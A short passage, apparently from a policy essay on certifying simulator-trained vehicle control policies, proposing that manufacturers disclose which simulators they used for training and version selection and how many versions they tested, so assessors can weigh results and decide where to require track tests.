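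A disclosure rule would avoid some of these problems. The manufacturer would state which simulators it used to train the policy, which it used to choose between versions, and how many versions it tested in each. An assessor could then decide how much weight to give each result and where to require a track test. Most of this information should already be in the manufacturer's development records, so collecting it would cost far less than building another simulator.
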